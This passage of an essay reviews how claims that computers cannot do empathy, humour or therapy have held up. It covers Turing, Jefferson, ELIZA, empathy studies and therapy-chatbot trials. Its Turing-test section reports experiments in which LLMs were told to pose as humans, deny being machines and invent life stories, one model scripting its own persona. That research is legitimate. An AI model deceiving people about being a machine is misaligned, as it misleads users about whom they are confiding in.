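# How confident claims that computers cannot handle social and emotional skills have fared

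## The claims and how to judge them

People have argued about which human abilities a machine could ever have since engineers built the first electronic computers in the 1940s, and social and emotional skills entered the argument early. Scientists, philosophers, economists and journalists have at various times said that machines could not comfort someone, make a joke, catch sarcasm, change a person's mind or win trust. Such a statement is an impossibility claim, whether it rules the skill out forever, for the foreseeable future, or until machines acquire something else, such as feelings or a body. The argument became practical after 2022, when chatbots built on large language models (LLMs) came into wide use. An LLM is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then tune to respond as people want.

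In a lecture on 9 June 1949, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson set out what a machine would have to do to equal a brain (date from Crosthwaite, 2011, *Clockwork Automata, Artificial Intelligence, and Why the Body of the Author Matters*). "No mechanism could feel (and not merely artificially signal, an easy contrivance)" pleasure or grief, he said, in words that the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) later quoted. Computers now write sonnets on request, but nobody has found a way to tell whether any of them feels anything. In the early 1980s, Time's essay *The Mind in the Machine* said that until a computer could "smile at an enemy, cheat at cards and pray in church" in one day, "no machine can touch us". Nobody has run that test, and it is unclear what would count as a computer praying. In 2019 the Topol Review, a plan for technology in Britain's National Health Service, listed empathy and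 compassion among the essential human skills that "AI cannot replicate". *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) gathered 15 studies of written replies to patients, and in 13 of them a chatbot scored higher for empathy than the clinicians did.

### Four kinds of claim

The boldest claim is that a machine will never be able to do something. Turing collected examples of the form "you will never be able to make one to do X", including being kind, having a sense of humour, and making someone fall in love with it. One working machine is enough to refute such a claim, but no number of failed machines can prove it. Turing noted that people usually gave no support for these claims, and he traced them to ordinary induction. People had seen thousands of machines, all ugly and useful only for one narrow purpose, and concluded that machines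 had to be like that.

Other people accept that computers could handle these skills, but "not for decades". In 2017 the consultancy McKinsey estimated that technology would match median human performance in social and emotional reasoning around 2050. By 2023, according to McKinsey's *What's the future of generative AI?*, its analysts had brought that date forward by 17 years, to about 2033. They had also moved their estimates for social and emotional output from about 2048 to 2031, and for sensing emotion from about 2037 to 2030. An advantage of dated claims is that everybody can see if they turn out wrong.

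A "not without feelings or a body" claim makes the skill depend on something machines lack. Jefferson would accept a machine's sonnet only if the machine wrote it "because of thoughts and emotions felt". The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, whom Time quoted, held that moods and bodily skills are so bound up with the rest of human thought that no set of explicit beliefs could stand in for the whole. On Dreyfus's account, lacking them should affect what a machine does, so a machine that performed well without them would be evidence against him. Jefferson made feeling part of the definition of the skill, so even a perfect sonnet from an unfeeling machine would not count against his claim.

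The last kind of claim is that a machine ought not to do a task, whether or not it can. The standard example is Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s. In a 1976 book, quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, he granted that "computers can make psychiatric judgments" but argued that they "ought not be given such tasks", even where they might reach correct decisions. No experiment on performance can refute that. But moral objections sometimes depend on a claim about what computers cannot do. In another passage of the book, quoted in The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, Weizenbaum reasoned that since nobody yet knew how to make computers wise, "we ought not now to give computers tasks that demand wisdom". Because of the word "now", this objection would lapse if someone found out how.

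The Topol Review, published by Health Education England as *Preparing the healthcare workforce to deliver the digital future* (2019), also mixes prediction with recommendation. It contains both the sentence about what AI cannot replicate and a recommendation that automation "should not replace human interaction". A reader can drop the prediction and keep the recommendation if the recommendation has other support.

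### Three senses of "can"

Saying that a machine "can" do something may mean that judges rate its output well. It may also mean that the output has the intended effect on people, such as calming a frightened patient or changing a doubter's mind, or that the machine has the inner state that the skill implies in a human being. Claims about output or effect are performance claims, and an experiment can test them. Claims about whether a machine feels or experiences something are inner-state claims, which performance alone does not settle.

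Empathy is the clearest case, partly because the word covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy is working out what another person feels, and affective empathy is sharing some of that feeling. Cognitive empathy overlaps with theory of mind, the wider ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. Suppose Anna leaves her keys on the table and her brother puts them in a drawer while she is out. A person with theory of mind expects Anna to look on the table, because she believes the keys are there. Cognitive empathy lets that person expect her to be annoyed when she doesn't find them, and affective empathy makes them feel some of her annoyance.

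The claim that "a computer cannot be empathic" is false for written output, on the evidence that Howcroft and colleagues collected. The computer came out ahead of humans in 13 of the 15 studies, which is more than enough to refute "cannot", although the evidence has weaknesses. The raters were clinicians, students, laypeople or stand-ins for patients, never the people who had asked the questions. Fourteen of the studies measured empathy with home-made scales or other unvalidated methods, and human doctors came out ahead in both dermatology studies. All the studies concerned text, so they did not test tone of voice or touch.

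Tests of cognitive empathy support the same conclusion. *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?* tested six LLMs, all since superseded, on five standard tests of emotional intelligence. In one item, test-takers choose the most likely reason a man suddenly feels afraid on his way home from work. The correct answer is footsteps in a dark alley, and the wrong ones include forgotten office keys. The models averaged 81% correct, compared with 56% for people. McKinsey's revised date for human-level emotional reasoning was still years away at that point, but its analysts meant work tasks, which are messier than multiple-choice questions about short scenarios.

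The same claim is harder to judge when it concerns effects on people. In a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) of health chatbots, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that better communication by the chatbot improved users' opinion of it and their psychological outcomes. Too few studies had measured health itself to say much about it. So a chatbot's manner can do people some good, but this finding is about chatbot design and doesn't show whether chatbots do as much good as clinicians. Also, nearly all the raters in the studies of written replies didn't know who had written what, whereas a patient usually does. People may rate the same message differently once they learn that a machine wrote it, which is called the label effect.

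Whether computers feel empathy remains unsettled. The emotional-intelligence researchers wrote that affective empathy "may remain out of reach for current systems", and they were right to say "may", since no test score bears directly on the question. Turing pointed out that, on the strictest view, the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be that machine, and that the same holds for other people. In practice we rely on what he called the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Someone who has seen all the ratings can therefore still say that a computer cannot be empathic, if they mean that it does not feel, but that claim gives them no grounds to predict that patients will find its letters cold.

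### Effect sizes in plain terms

Studies of this kind use different scales, such as 1 to 5 or 0 to 10, so researchers convert their results to a common unit, the standardised effect size, usually written *d*. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out individual scores are. If chatbot replies average 7 points, human replies average 6, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.5.

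The number means little to most readers as it stands, but it translates into a contest. Draw one reply at random from the higher-scoring group and one from the lower. The chance that the first beats the second is

Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The √2 enters because the gap between two random draws varies more than a single draw does, by exactly that factor. The formula assumes that both groups follow bell curves of equal width, which is only roughly true of ratings on a five-point scale.

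| *d* | Chance that the higher group wins a random pairing |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 64% |
| 0.8 | 71% |
| 1.2 | 80% |

Howcroft and colleagues could pool 13 of their 15 studies, all of them on ChatGPT running GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and found an effect of 0.87 in the chatbot's favour. That is equivalent to a 73% chance that the chatbot's reply beats the clinician's in a random pairing, or to a lead of about two points on a ten-point scale. The margin of error ran from 0.54 to 1.20, or from 65% to 80%. Results varied between studies far more than chance would explain, so 0.87 is an average over quite different situations and a poor guide to any single clinic.

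### Hand-written rules and trained models

Many of the older claims assumed that a computer can do only what somebody is able to spell out, which is no longer true. In ELIZA, Weizenbaum wrote out by hand which words the program should look for and what it should print on finding them. The word "everybody", for instance, outranked "I" and could produce the question "Who in particular are you thinking of". Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, argued in 1961 that one machine can imitate another only if someone can describe the other "exactly, and in all detail", and that nobody could do that for the brain. Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, reported the same difficulty from researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. People sort the patterns they see on a basis that is often "too complex to be specified explicitly", yet the programmer had to specify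 it. Minsky's *Why People Think Computers Can't* describes the popular version of this reasoning, which is that no computer can have a gift that nobody can explain.

An LLM avoids the difficulty because nobody has to specify the skill. Developers start with a network of billions of adjustable numbers and an enormous body of human writing. The network takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each word, or piece of a word, that might come next. A procedure then adjusts all the numbers slightly so that the word that did come next would have had a higher probability. Over trillions of words, the network picks up the regularities that help prediction. The writing includes novels, letters, arguments on internet forums and advice to the bereaved, so those regularities include how people talk when they are hurt and how others respond.

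A network at this stage continues any text in any direction and is poor at conversation, so developers tune it. First they train it on examples of good answers, many of them written by people for this purpose. Next they show human raters two or more answers to the same message and ask which is better, train a second model to predict the raters' choices, and adjust the LLM so that its answers score well with that second model. Developers have since added other signals, such as ratings by other models and tasks with checkable answers, but they still use human preferences. In the empathy studies, a new set of raters judges a chatbot that developers have already tuned to please raters, so its high ratings are unsurprising and do not by themselves show that it helps patients.

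### Five questions for any claim

Claims as varied as these are comparable only if each one faces the same questions.

1. What were the exact words? In 1970 a reporter for *Life* magazine had the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky promising, within three to eight years, a machine able to "play office politics, tell a joke". Minsky denied having said it, as Muehlhauser (2016) found when he traced famous AI forecasts to their sources. Dreyfus has the opposite trouble: he often wrote that something was impossible for a "digital computer" when he meant a computer running hand-written rules.
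2. What was the time limit? Some claims have one that readers overlook. The British government asked the Topol Review for advice about the next two decades, so the review's "cannot" runs at least to 2039.
3. What reason did the person give? A claim can fail although its reason was sound. Shannon was right that nobody could describe the brain in full, and learning from examples made the description unnecessary.
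4. What test does the claim imply? A claim about ratings or sales implies one. "No machine can touch us" does not.
5. What was the result, and who measured it on whom? One news article, *Artificial intelligence shows more empathy towards patients than doctors do*, informed readers that patients had rated the chatbots as warmer, when the raters were onlookers.

A collection of such claims is also likely to be unrepresentative. A flat "never" that proved wrong makes a better story than a careful remark that proved right, so people retell it more often. Muehlhauser found the same problem with optimistic forecasts. About 70% of the 65 forecasts of human-level AI he examined came from just three clusters of people, and he suspected that many were in the collection because they were easy to find. His best example is from 1960, when Herbert Simon, another founder of the field, said that within twenty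 years machines would be capable of "doing any work that a man can do". People still quote this as an example of early hype, but hardly anyone quotes another forecast from the same passage, which was right for 1980. Simon said that people would keep their greatest advantage in, among other things, services "where face-to-face human interaction is of the essence".

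## Jefferson, Turing and the list of things a machine would never do

Jefferson gave "The mind of mechanical man" as the Lister Oration in London in 1949. He was professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where engineers had recently got an early computer working, and newspapers were calling such machines electronic brains. He required the machine to compose its sonnet out of felt emotion and to "not only write it but know that it had written it". It also had to grieve when its valves fused, enjoy flattery and be charmed by sex. In a 1960 postscript, he called the lecture "a protest against jumping to conclusions".

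In *Can machines think?*, Gonçalves draws attention to a less famous argument in the lecture, about the electromechanical tortoises of the neurophysiologist Grey Walter. Jefferson accepted that such a toy might avoid light and cold well enough to fool credulous people, but said that another tortoise would quickly find it "a puzzling companion and a disappointing mate". He reasoned that hormones and emotion affect everything an animal does, so nobody can explain its behaviour from nerve circuits alone. This is a prediction about performance, since it implies that a machine without glands should soon give itself away in company.

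Turing, who was working on the Manchester computer, replied in The Times two days after the lecture. He saw no reason to rule out sonnets, though he added that a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated by another machine". The argument continued at the university that autumn, and notes of a meeting on 27 October survive as *The Mind and the Computing Machine*. Jefferson accepted that breathing was mechanical but not that "Mind" was. The philosopher Dorothy Emmet thought the vital difference was that a machine is not conscious. When Turing described a machine that went back over its steps after reaching a contradiction, Jefferson asked whether human beings did that kind of thing. Turing answered that mathematicians did.

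Gonçalves thinks these exchanges changed the test that Turing proposed. Turing's usual example of machine intelligence had been chess, but the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi was unimpressed because the rules of chess can be written down. In his 1950 paper, Turing switched to conversation.

### Turing's three replies

Turing's list of things no machine would ever do has sixteen items. They include being kind, being friendly, having a sense of humour, telling right from wrong, making mistakes, falling in love, making someone fall in love with the machine, and enjoying strawberries and cream.

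Turing put most of these beliefs down to people's experience of earlier machines, whose faults he blamed largely on their tiny storage. He argued that machines lacked variety of behaviour only because they lacked storage capacity. He compared the sceptics to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. His explanation has held up well, although he may have underestimated the storage required. He estimated that about a billion binary digits, or 125 megabytes, would be enough. LLaMa-3.1-405B, an LLM that Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion adjustable numbers, which at their usual precision take up more than six thousand times as much storage.

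But explaining where a belief came from does not show that it is false. The philosopher Wolfe Mays made this kind of objection in *Can Machines Think?*, an early reply to Turing. He pointed out that nothing in logic prevents elephants from having wings, yet there may be good physical reasons why they have none. He thought nobody could know whether a large enough computer could hold a conversation, "at least not until fifty years time", and he suspected that computers were already approaching a limit of size. This was a fair answer while Turing had only a conjecture, but it no longer held once engineers had built machines that could converse.

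Turing also suspected that many items on the list were the argument from consciousness in disguise. If he described a method by which a machine could do one of these things, people were unmoved, because any such method would be mechanical and therefore "rather base". People who react this way never doubted that a machine could do it. The point is still useful against someone who says that a machine can't be kind, by asking what they would say if it behaved kindly every time.

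Mays would deny any disguise. He holds that a word like "enjoyment" has meaning only by reference to private feelings, so people who say that a machine enjoys nothing are using the word correctly. This is convincing for enjoying strawberries and falling in love, but less so for friendliness, which we judge largely by how somebody treats us. It fails for making someone fall in love, which requires only the other person's feelings.

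Jefferson openly demanded that a machine have feelings, and Turing replied that we have no proof that other people have them either. He thought Jefferson would accept an oral examination as a test rather than conclude that he could be certain of no mind but his own. In Turing's imagined example, an examiner asks a machine whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in its sonnet, and the machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", and the machine replies that this would scan but nobody wants to be compared to one. Turing doubted that Jefferson would call such answers "an easy contrivance", a phrase Turing took to cover tricks like playing a recording.

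This is a strong answer to people who claim to *know* that a machine feels nothing, and it is also right about contrivances. An LLM can take the examination because the poem it has just produced is part of the text from which it computes its next reply. If answering questions about a sonnet counts as "knowing" that one wrote it, machines now meet that part of Jefferson's demand.

Mays thought that Turing had offered a false choice, because we can say that we know our own minds directly and other people's indirectly without becoming solipsists. He also read Jefferson as making a claim about causes, that people write sonnets because of what they feel. A good sonnet and good answers to questions about it cannot show that feeling produced either, because the cause might be "a bank of relays". LLMs have made this objection stronger. When a friend says she is sad, we believe her partly because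 she is built as we are and we would say it for the same reason. An LLM has learned from a great deal of human writing about sadness, so it would talk convincingly about sadness whether or not it felt any. Turing was right that we never have proof of another's feelings, but that does not make conversation equally good evidence of feeling in a person and in an LLM.

Six items on the list bear directly on company and affection.

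| "A machine will never…" | Kind of claim | Verdict in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| make someone fall in love with it | Performance | False. People have fallen in love with chatbots. |
| be kind | Mixture | False of written replies, which raters often find more empathic than clinicians' replies. Unsettled as to goodwill. |
| be friendly | Mixture | False of short typed chats with strangers. Unsettled as to liking anyone. |
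| have a sense of humour | Mixture | False of writing jokes that people find funny. Unsettled as to being amused. |
| fall in love | Inner state | Unsettled. A typed declaration of love is no evidence. |
| enjoy strawberries and cream | Inner state | True of chatbots so far, which cannot taste anything. |

Turing thought that trying to build a machine that enjoyed strawberries would be "idiotic", but he did not think the item trivial, because a machine that cannot share such pleasures may be incapable of some kinds of friendliness. A missing inner state would then show in the machine's performance, as Jefferson had predicted about the tortoise.

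### Playing the imitation game

In the first version of Turing's game, an interrogator exchanged typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and had to work out which was which. The man tried to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tried to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. Gonçalves reads this as a quiet answer to Jefferson, because it compares a machine with a real person much as Jefferson had compared a toy tortoise with a real one. This is an inference, since Turing never mentions the tortoise, but he did own a copy of the oration and marked it in pencil.

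Turing forecast that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) points out that this was a prediction for around the year 2000, not a pass mark. The usual standard now is whether judges do better than chance.

The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen started with an easier version, in which each judge talked for five minutes to a single partner. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, compared with 22% for Weizenbaum's ELIZA and only 67% for actual humans (*People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, 2024). A judge with one partner has nobody to compare it with and may simply be inclined to answer "human".

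Their next experiments, first reported in 2025, restored the third player. The published version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), describes 1,023 games among 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers. In each game, the judge had five minutes to question a person and a machine on a split screen. Some of the LLMs received an instruction to convince the judge that they were human, plus background about the game and recent news. Others also received a persona, a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. In a later round with 205 new participants, games lasted fifteen minutes.

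| Machine | Time limit | How often judges picked it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 5 minutes | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 5 minutes | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1 without persona | 5 minutes | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 5 minutes | 36% |
| ELIZA | 5 minutes | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 5 minutes | 21% |
| GPT-5 with persona | 15 minutes | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1 with persona | 15 minutes | 56% |
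| ELIZA | 15 minutes | 17% |

The test included ELIZA to check that the judges were trying, and its low scores show that most of them were. Judges chose GPT-4.5 with a persona over the real person beside it nearly three times out of four. The table also shows that Turing's forecast was modest. Judges facing GPT-4.5 without a persona were right 64% of the time, already within his 70% limit, and even ELIZA missed that limit by only seven points.

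Jones and Bergen say a machine can seem more human than a human because judges compare each partner with their own idea of people and of machines. Some judges chose ELIZA as the human because it was sarcastic, or because "I don't think AI would be so rude". A score above 50% therefore partly reflects what judges expect of a chatbot, and could fall as their expectations change.

The judges' questions were mostly social. In 61% of games they made small talk and in half they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, while only 12% included tests of knowledge or reasoning. Questions about human experiences were among the least effective, probably because the models had learned from so much writing about experiences such as love. Judges did best when they typed nonsense or told their partner to ignore its instructions. Not knowing something was also a good sign that a partner was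 human. Turing had expected something like this. In his sample game, the witness takes half a minute to add 34957 and 70764 and gives an answer that is 100 too low.

### Replications and harder versions

The best independent replication so far comes from Finland. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen, in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had 36 people play in Finnish against ChatGPT 5.2, with no time limit. Games lasted 30 to 100 minutes. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that Finns would spot the machine, because Finnish is scarce in training text and its spoken form differs greatly from the written one. At the end, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Judges cited colloquial Finnish as the mark of a human in 23 exchanges and were right in only two of them.

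With so few judges, the result is also compatible with a true success rate of nearly two in three, so it is weaker evidence than the American experiments. But it does address the worry that their results were due to the persona the researchers wrote. Here the model wrote its own persona after reading a short description of the experiment. Its list of habits to avoid included "continual friendly validation", so part of its plan for passing as a person was to be less agreeable than chatbots usually are.

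Machines have done less well in other tests. In *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!*, Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues (2026) put 17 people and 19 LLMs into three-minute group chats, four to a room, and found that people only sometimes mistook the models for humans. Segersven and Henttonen also describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which an LLM got the slang and the facts right but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Of these experiments, the climbing test best supports Jefferson's idea that a machine's lack of a body will show. However, it covered only one model and one sport, and asking about experience in general did little to help the American judges.

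It also matters whether the judge knows the person. *Individual Turing Test* (2026) had LLMs imitate one particular person, using that person's data. Five strangers often preferred the imitations to the real replies, whereas seven acquaintances chose the real replies most often. Wellyanto and colleagues built an imitation of a team member from ten years of messages and tested it on 20 friends and colleagues in live chats of up to ten minutes. Thirteen picked the real person. In ten more games, the machine competed against friends imitating the same person, and judges preferred the machine in seven. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the rules barred the questions a suspicious friend would ask first, such as what they had given the person for a birthday.

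The experiments refute Jefferson's prediction for typed conversation between strangers. A machine can pass as ordinary company for fifteen minutes and probably for an hour. The experiments do not test voice, touch or the years of friendship that "companion" and "mate" imply. The Turing test is also "a game about lying for the models", Jones told UC San Diego Today's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, since a model wins by denying that it is a machine and inventing a life story. A patient or a customer usually knows that the other party is a machine and wants comfort or advice from it, so a high score in the imitation game is little evidence of how well it would serve them.

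## Machines as psychotherapists, from ELIZA to clinical trials

Several psychiatrists were early enthusiasts for automated therapy, while Weizenbaum, a programmer, was appalled by it. In his 1949 book *Giant Brains*, before any such program existed, the computing pioneer Edmund Berkeley predicted machines that would act as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists. In *AI*, a column for a manufacturing magazine, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1988) counted this forecast among the field's unwarranted expectations, because Berkeley had based it on how fast machines like ENIAC could multiply. Brooks reread the column in 2025 and noted that Berkeley's first two predictions had come true, "but not his third".

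### How ELIZA worked

People confided in ELIZA even though it was a very simple program. Weizenbaum (1966) published the whole method, hoping that readers would decide they could have written the program themselves. The program's rules were stored in a separate file called a script. The famous script, later named DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian therapist, who keeps patients talking by reflecting their statements back to them.

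One sentence in the conversation Weizenbaum printed was "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." ELIZA dealt with it as follows.

1. It reads from left to right and works on a single phrase. It reaches the comma without having found a keyword, so it throws away "Well".
2. It swaps pronouns as it goes. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. It picks the keyword with the highest rank. The only one here is "my", with a rank of 2. The top rank in the script, 50, belongs to words like "computer", which can produce the question "Do computers worry you".
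4. It tries the decomposition rules for "my", which are patterns for cutting up a sentence. The first needs "your" followed by a family word, such as "mother" or "wife", and "boyfriend" is not on the list. The second accepts anything that contains "your", and cuts the text into what comes before that word, the word itself and what comes after.
5. It fills in a reassembly rule, which is a template with a gap. The first template is "your" plus the third piece, so ELIZA prints "YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE". The next sentence to fit the same pattern gets the next template, "Why do you say your", and so on down the list.

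Because "my" was the top keyword, ELIZA also stored a second version of the sentence for later. Near the end of the conversation the user typed only "Bullies", which contains no keyword, so ELIZA responded with the oldest sentence in its store, a question about whether that had anything to do with her boyfriend making her come here. The reply looks like the remark of a therapist who has been listening and has just made a connection.

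Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can get away with seeming to know nothing. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the question has a purpose. The patient thus supplies the understanding, and Weizenbaum admitted that one of ELIZA's main objectives was "the concealment of its lack of understanding". He thought a better test of understanding was whether the program could draw valid conclusions from what people told it, which ELIZA could not.

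### The secretary and the psychiatrists

Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA for months. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. People usually retell this as proof that she felt the machine understood her, but she may only have wanted to keep her private life from her employer, as she would if she were writing a diary. Weizenbaum drew the stronger conclusion, writing in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

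The evidence for that is thin. Berry and Ciston (2024) found several versions of the famous conversation, including a draft from March 1965 in which the user hopes to get along with her father rather than her mother. They think Weizenbaum probably assembled the printed text from more than one conversation. The stories show that some people quickly became absorbed in talking to ELIZA, but they contain no measurements of whether anyone felt better afterward.

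In a 1972 interview quoted by Berry and Ciston, Weizenbaum described some psychiatrists as "instant converts" who kept urging him to develop ELIZA for psychiatric use. Doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital were more cautious. The convert who shocked Weizenbaum most was the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby, who seriously proposed having a program like ELIZA do part of a psychiatrist's work. According to Knud Fjeldsted, who produced a Danish microcomputer version of ELIZA in the 1980s, Weizenbaum thought the proposal showed more about Colby's low opinion of psychiatry than about what computers could do.

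### Weizenbaum's two objections

In the 1976 book, Weizenbaum wrote that he had always assumed that anyone helping another person cope with emotional problems had to "participate in the other's experience of those problems" and come to understand them largely through "empathic recognition". He had not imagined that a practising psychiatrist would want to replace this with "pure technique".

This first objection is a factual claim of the "not without feelings" kind. If it is right, a program that shares nothing of a patient's experience will fail to help. His second objection is the moral one, that computers ought not to do this job even if they can.

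The factual objection seems to be that helping people requires affective empathy, which nobody has shown a chatbot to have. If chatbots do help people, either helping does not require affective empathy or chatbots have it. Weizenbaum would have rejected both conclusions.

### Trials against a book or a waiting list

The first trials tested chatbots closer to ELIZA than to ChatGPT. Woebot, for example, followed decision trees written by hand and delivered cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to notice and change unhelpful patterns of thought. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) gave Woebot to college students for two weeks, in what they believed was the first randomised trial of a text-based therapy chatbot. These students' depression fell more than that of students given a self-help e-book. The review *Digital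 Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth* reports an effect size of 0.44, which means a Woebot user had a 62% chance of doing better than a reader of the e-book. The same review describes a later trial in which Woebot did no worse than a clinician-led CBT group over four weeks, although that trial reported neither an effect size nor a significance test.

An LLM can hold a much freer conversation. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) tested Therabot, an LLM that a Dartmouth College team had tuned on therapy dialogues curated by experts. The researchers advertised on Meta's platforms and recruited 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They gave 106 of them Therabot, with daily prompts for four weeks and optional use for four more,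 and put the other 104 on a waiting list.

After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by 6.1 points among Therabot users and 2.6 points among people on the waiting list, according to an outside appraisal, The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. After eight weeks, they had fallen by 7.9 and 4.2 points. A five-point drop is enough for patients to notice. The effect size for anxiety at four weeks was 0.84, which means a Therabot user had a 72% chance of improving more than someone on the waiting list. The effect on worries about weight was about the same.

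Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) summarises the depression result as an average reduction of 51%. That overstates what the chatbot added, because over eight weeks people on the waiting list improved more than half as much as those using Therabot. Depressed people often volunteer for a trial when they feel worst, and many then recover somewhat with or without treatment.

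Nicholas Jacobson, who led the Therabot work, also called the results "comparable to what we would see" with the best cognitive therapy from outpatient clinics (Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits*, 2025). But the trial had no human therapists, so his comparison is with different patients in other studies. Participants also knew whether they had the chatbot or were waiting, which can affect how people answer questionnaires about their mood. About 27% were already receiving other treatment. Random assignment should have spread these people fairly evenly between the two groups, but Therabot may have worked partly as an addition to ordinary care.

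An untreated comparison group also can't show whether the therapeutic design matters. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, randomly assigned 185 adults to a purpose-built therapy chatbot, to ordinary ChatGPT or to questionnaires alone. The therapy chatbot's users did slightly better on depression and anxiety, but the differences between the groups were not significant. The trial was a small pilot, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. Still, it gives reason to doubt that every chatbot with a therapist's manner will produce results like Therabot's.

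### Can patients bond with a program?

Weizenbaum's objection became more precise once researchers began to measure the therapeutic alliance, the patient's sense of a bond and shared goals with a therapist. Critics predicted that no alliance would form without human empathy, and that digital therapy would therefore work less well. In *Evidence of Human-Level Bonds Established With a Digital Conversational Agent*, Darcy, Daniels and colleagues (2021), all employees of Woebot's maker, set out to test this prediction on Woebot users. They used the Working Alliance Inventory, a standard questionnaire for patients of human therapists.

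The prediction has done badly. *Artificial intelligence in mental health care*, a review of earlier reviews, reports that chatbot users average about 3.36 out of 5 on the inventory and 3.80 on the questions about their bond with the chatbot. Patients give human CBT therapists similar scores. Therabot users' scores varied widely but averaged 3.59, about the same as those of outpatients with a human therapist.

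Some of this agreement may come from the questionnaire. People who chose to use a chatbot and kept using it probably like chatbots more than most patients do, and they may also expect less of one than of a psychologist. The family psychologist Ray Guarendi told The Washington Times (2026) that AI cannot form the *genuine* alliance that an experienced therapist provides. If "genuine" means that the therapist must care in return, no patient questionnaire can test the claim, because it concerns an inner state. Guarendi also argued that AI "can never observe the nonverbal cues" on which good therapy depends. That is true of typed chat, but "never" is too strong, since a computer can have a camera and a microphone.

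### Kai and group therapy

The largest of these trials did include human therapists. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to three groups for twelve weeks. One group of 336 used Kai, an LLM-based program that works in ordinary messaging apps, remembers earlier conversations and offers short exercises. Another 331 attended weekly 90-minute group sessions with licensed psychologists, and 328 went on a waiting list.

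| Result after 12 weeks | Kai against group therapy | Kai against waiting list |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety, 0 to 21 | 2.17 points lower | 2.15 points lower |
| Depression, 0 to 27 | No clear difference | 1.99 points lower |
| Well-being, 0 to 100 | 5.72 points higher | 9.16 points higher |
| Post-traumatic stress | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Clinically anxious students who fell below the cut-off | 57.9% against 14.4% | 57.9% against 9.8% |

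In the anxiety row, Kai beat the psychologists by about as much as it beat no treatment. Dolan (2026) points out in *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression* that the group sessions did not reduce anxiety significantly more than waiting did. So Kai outperformed a human treatment that was not working for anxiety in this trial, which is much less impressive than outperforming an effective one.

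The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing* (2025), suggests a reason. It put 20 students in each therapy group, which leaves four and a half minutes per student in a 90-minute session. Kai's users could talk to it one-to-one at any hour, and they did so for an average of 83 minutes a week, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). The trial therefore compared human with machine and group with individual attention at the same time. The registration also describes a planned second experiment with individual weekly counselling as the comparison, which would test Weizenbaum's claim much better.

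It isn't clear how much the students gained. Amandeep Jutla, a psychiatrist at Columbia University, told The Washington Times that the numerical improvement might not mean that people felt less anxious or depressed. The recovery rates look far more impressive than the two-point difference in average anxiety, but many students may have started just above the cut-off, so that a small improvement counted as recovery. This is plausible in a group with mild to moderate distress.

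Anat Shoshani, the lead author, is also chief psychologist at Kai.ai. Students reported their own symptoms, and about 35% of each group had dropped out by the three-month follow-up, according to Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*. The registration is dated six weeks after the trial's published start, which makes it weaker evidence of what the researchers planned in advance. Still, the advantage over the waiting list appeared for both anxiety and depression, and it persisted at follow-up among those who stayed. Group members' ratings of their psychologists' warmth and competence were similar to Kai users' ratings of the program. In HCPLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*, Shoshani said that Kai is "not a therapist".

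### When clinicians rate the sessions

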